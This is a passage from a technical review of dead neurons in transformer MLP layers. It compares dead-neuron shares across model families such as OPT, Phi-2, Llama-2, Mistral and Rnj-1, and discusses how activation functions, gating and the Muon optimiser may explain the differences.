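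|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | no | 23.35 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | GELU | no | 21.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | yes | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | yes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first layer has about 3,800 dead neurons in OPT-6.7B, five or six in Llama-2-7B and three in Mistral-7B. Quantising the weights to 4 bits made little difference to the first layer's share of dead neurons, which went from 23.35% to 23.43% in OPT-6.7B and from 21.51% to 21.46% in Phi-2.

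The datasets are narrow, and the prompts all ask for a one-word answer. A neuron that responds only to code would look dead on them, so the shares of dead neurons in OPT and Phi-2 might be lower on more varied text. The near-zero shares for the other families are more reliable, because adding more text cannot raise them.

Singh and Sajjad hypothesise that Llama, Qwen and Mistral have so few dead neurons because they use SiLU. One possible reason is that SiLU makes it easier for dead neurons to recover during training. A neuron whose pre-activation is always negative gets no gradient with ReLU. It gets some with GELU and, when the pre-activation is far below zero, much more with SiLU. At a pre-activation of −3, the magnitude of the slope is about 0.088 for SiLU and 0.012 for GELU. At −5, it is about 0.027 for SiLU and 0.000007 for GELU, so a GELU neuron that far below zero is almost as unlikely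 to recover as a ReLU neuron, while a SiLU neuron still can.

The other way is through the counting rule. A SiLU neuron's output stays within the ±0.1 band only when its pre-activation is below about −3.5 or close to zero. Neurons with a pre-activation of −2 on every token would therefore count as live with SiLU but dead with GELU or ReLU. Counting the gates that are never positive would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

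Phi-2 shows that neurons can be dead even when the activation function doesn't output exact zeros. It has the same pattern as OPT-6.7B, with about a fifth of the neurons dead in the first layer and almost none in later layers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of SiLU, because every SiLU model in the table is also gated and has no MLP biases, while OPT and Phi-2 are ungated and have biases. A negative bias can hold a neuron below zero on all inputs. Any of these differences, or the training data, could explain why the SiLU models differ from the other two.

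Phi-2 also has many neurons that do nearly the same thing. On the reading-comprehension texts, Singh and Sajjad found 907,352 pairs of neurons with an absolute correlation above 0.8, against 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. Some of these could be pairs of dead neurons. A dead ReLU neuron has a constant output, so it can't correlate with anything, but a dead GELU neuron still has tiny outputs that vary from token to token. The roughly 2,200 dead neurons in Phi-2's first layer form 2.4 million pairs, more than enough to account for the total. The published totals combine the layers, so they can't be used to check whether dead neurons are the reason.

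These counts don't show how the dead fraction changes with size. Four of the five families have only one model in the comparison, and the two Qwen models both have a share of 0.00%. Testing a single size can also mislead. For example, if Voita and colleagues had tested only OPT-350M, they would have concluded that OPT has no dead neurons. The counts also cover only the first, middle and last layers, so they could miss dead neurons in other layers, such as the second to tenth.

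### What ReLU reveals in Falcon and Llama

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the share of outputs that are zero on Wikipedia text in OPT-6.7B and two models of similar size that use smooth activations. The share was 97% in OPT-6.7B, 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU without a gate, and 0% in the first version of Llama 7B, which uses gated SiLU.

The researchers then replaced GELU and SiLU with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy over nine tests.

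| Model | Zero outputs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B with ReLU | 94% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B with ReLU | 62% | 67.1% |

The extra training hardly changed the distribution of pre-activations, so Falcon's pre-activations must already have been negative on roughly 94% of tokens. GELU had turned those negative values into small outputs instead of zeros. Falcon's pre-activations are negative nearly as often as OPT's, and the gap between 97% and 1% comes mostly from the activation function.

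Llama is denser even with ReLU, but many of its active neurons fire only weakly. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated that replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(z − 1) would raise the share of outputs that are zero from 62% to about 95%, which would mean that about a third of its pre-activations lie between 0 and 1.

These figures set only loose upper limits on the share of dead neurons. At most 62% of the neurons in the altered Llama can be dead, and at most 94% in the altered Falcon. The altered Falcon could therefore have as large a share of dead neurons as OPT-66B's worst layers, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't count them.

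They did run an experiment that could test Singh and Sajjad's hypothesis. They trained four copies of OPT-1.3B from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using activations of the form

f(z) = z × σ(βz)

where σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). With β = 1 this is SiLU, with β = 1.7 it is close to GELU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. The fourth copy used β = 8. All four reached similar accuracy, and sparsity rose with β. Because the copies share their architecture and data, a count of never-positive neurons in each would show whether SiLU itself keeps neurons alive. Gating could not confuse the result, since OPT has none.

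### Dead neurons in newer gated models

Gated models with smooth activations can also develop dead neurons. *Aurora* reports that some neurons effectively died in its own SwiGLU models trained with Muon, and it examines two open models trained by others for the same problem.

Dead neurons are harder to find in a finished model, because it has no record of the updates each neuron received. The researchers kept the weights fixed, fed the model text for 1,000 steps and accumulated the gradients as training would. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical output was tiny and its share of the update that Muon would make was below 1% of the layer's average for both the gate weights and the linear weights.

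The output threshold is relative to the layer's median, so it adapts to each layer's scale, unlike a fixed band of ±0.1. A tiny update alone does not make a neuron count as dead, because a neuron can have small gradients for other reasons, such as having already learned its task. In the later layers, the researchers found neurons with tiny updates but large outputs, which they did not count as dead.

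Rnj-1, whose gates use GELU, has roughly 5,600 dead neurons, or 1.1% of its 524,288. They are concentrated in the early layers, and the share stays below 0.1% after the tenth layer. OPT-6.7B has the same total number of neurons, and Singh and Sajjad count about 3,800 dead ones in its first layer alone. The criteria for counting a neuron as dead differ too much for a close comparison, but in both models the dead neurons are concentrated in the early layers.

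The other model, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Its first layer is an ordinary MLP with 8,192 neurons, and 28.6% of them were dead, a larger share than Singh and Sajjad found in the first layer of OPT-6.7B. The later layers consist of many small experts, and the researchers found no dead neurons in the experts they inspected.

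They had predicted this difference. Muon lets some neurons receive tiny updates when an MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, but it evens out the updates when there are fewer, as in these small experts. Enlarging a model by adding small experts may therefore avoid the problem, while widening a single MLP may not. Dead neurons are also harder to count in experts. Each expert handles only the tokens the model sends to it, so a neuron might look dead just because its expert received little text.

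The SwiGLU models in *Aurora* are evidence that SiLU gates alone aren't enough to keep neurons alive. They don't refute Singh and Sajjad's explanation for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, because Muon has its own way of causing neurons to die. But they show that other gated models won't necessarily have a dead fraction as low as those three families do.

### Models that still produce exact zeros

Squared ReLU outputs exact zeros, so dead neurons could be counted strictly in recent models that use it, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family and Adept's Persimmon-8B (2023). Neither appears to have a published dead-neuron count. Zhu and colleagues measured 92.7% sparsity in Nemotron-H, but that is consistent with almost any dead fraction up to 92.7%.

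Their method would make dead neurons easy to count, though. To save memory during training, it stores only the non-zero outputs of each MLP, along with a mask of one bit per neuron and token that records where they belong. A neuron is dead on a batch if all its bits are 0. Combining the masks of many batches would give the dead fraction of every layer with almost no overhead.

*Aurora* reports that many neurons in a squared-ReLU model trained with Muon stopped receiving meaningful updates early in training and never recovered, much as in the SwiGLU models, but it gives no dead fraction for the squared-ReLU model. The other ReLU counts come from smaller or specially trained models. The first encoder layer of T5-Base had no dead neurons, while more than 30% of neurons died in the models that *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* trained with a penalty on activity.

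Training results give some indirect evidence about how much ReLU's zeros worsen prediction. *Stochastic activations* compares gated models trained with ReLU and with SiLU at two sizes. On held-out text, the ReLU model's prediction error was higher by 0.039 at 1.5 billion parameters (2.161 against 2.122) and by 0.069 at 3 billion (2.043 against 1.974). Mirzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between activations in ungated models with 1.3 billion parameters.

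A gap that widens with size is consistent with larger ReLU models losing more neurons. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model also trained on more text, 80 billion tokens instead of 47 billion.

The same researchers then let gradients through on the negative side for most of training. For each negative input, the model used SiLU with a probability of 30% and ReLU otherwise, and it switched to ReLU alone for the last 5% of steps. At 3 billion parameters, the best such model had a loss of 1.992 when run with ReLU, much closer to the loss of the SiLU model than to that of the model trained with ReLU throughout. Blocking the gradient therefore seems to do more harm than the zeros themselves. It is unclear whether it does so by killing neurons, because the losses don't show how many died.

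### Counts and gaps by family

The table lists the counts for pretrained models. A dash means none of the studies discussed here gives a figure. The counting rules differ between rows: exact zeros for OPT and T5, the ±0.1 band for Phi-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the two conditions from *Aurora* for Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2.

| Family | Activation | Gated | Sizes counted | Text sample | Dead share |
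|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ReLU | no | eight, 125M to 66B | over 20 million tokens | above 70% in some early layers of 66B; none in 350M |
| T5 | ReLU | no | one, 220M | 409,600 tokens | 0% in the first encoder layer |
| Phi | GELU | no | one, 2.7B | five datasets | 21.51% in the first layer |
| Llama-2 | SiLU | yes | one, 7B | five datasets | 0.05% in the first layer |
| Mistral | SiLU | yes | one, 7B | five datasets | 0.02% in the first layer |
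| Qwen2.5 | SiLU | yes | two, 3B and 7B | five datasets | 0.00% in the three layers tested |
| Rnj-1 | GELU | yes | one, 8.3B | four datasets | 1.1% of the whole model |
| Laguna-XS.2 | – | – | one, 33.4B | four datasets | 28.6% of the first layer |
| Nemotron-H | squared ReLU | no | – | – | – |
| Persimmon | squared ReLU | no | – | – | – |
| Falcon | GELU | no | – | – | – |
| GPT-2, Pythia, BERT | GELU | no | – | – | – |
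| Gemma 3 | GELU | yes | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 | SiLU | yes | – | – | – |

Even a complete table might not support a single explanation, because early layers function differently across model families. In OPT, many early neurons detect a token and then make that token less likely to come next. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that in gated models, neurons that weaken what they detect lie mostly in the later layers, while the early and middle layers contain mainly neurons that strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream. The idea that OPT's early layers run out of simple patterns to detect may therefore not apply to gated models, whatever their dead fractions turn out to be.

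Pythia would be the most useful family to measure next. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all had the same training data, and checkpoints from throughout training are public. Like Phi-2, they use GELU without a gate. Kong and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of unusual neurons in the second MLP of Pythia-1.4B and of OPT-1.3B. Most values centre near zero in the Pythia neuron, while the peak is below zero in the OPT neuron. If that holds for the rest of the layer, fewer neurons should be negative on every token in Pythia than in OPT, but the plots show only neurons selected for their odd distributions. Counting dead neurons at every Pythia size, once by the sign of the pre-activation and once by the ±0.1 band, would show whether their share rises with size without ReLU and whether the rise depends on the criterion.
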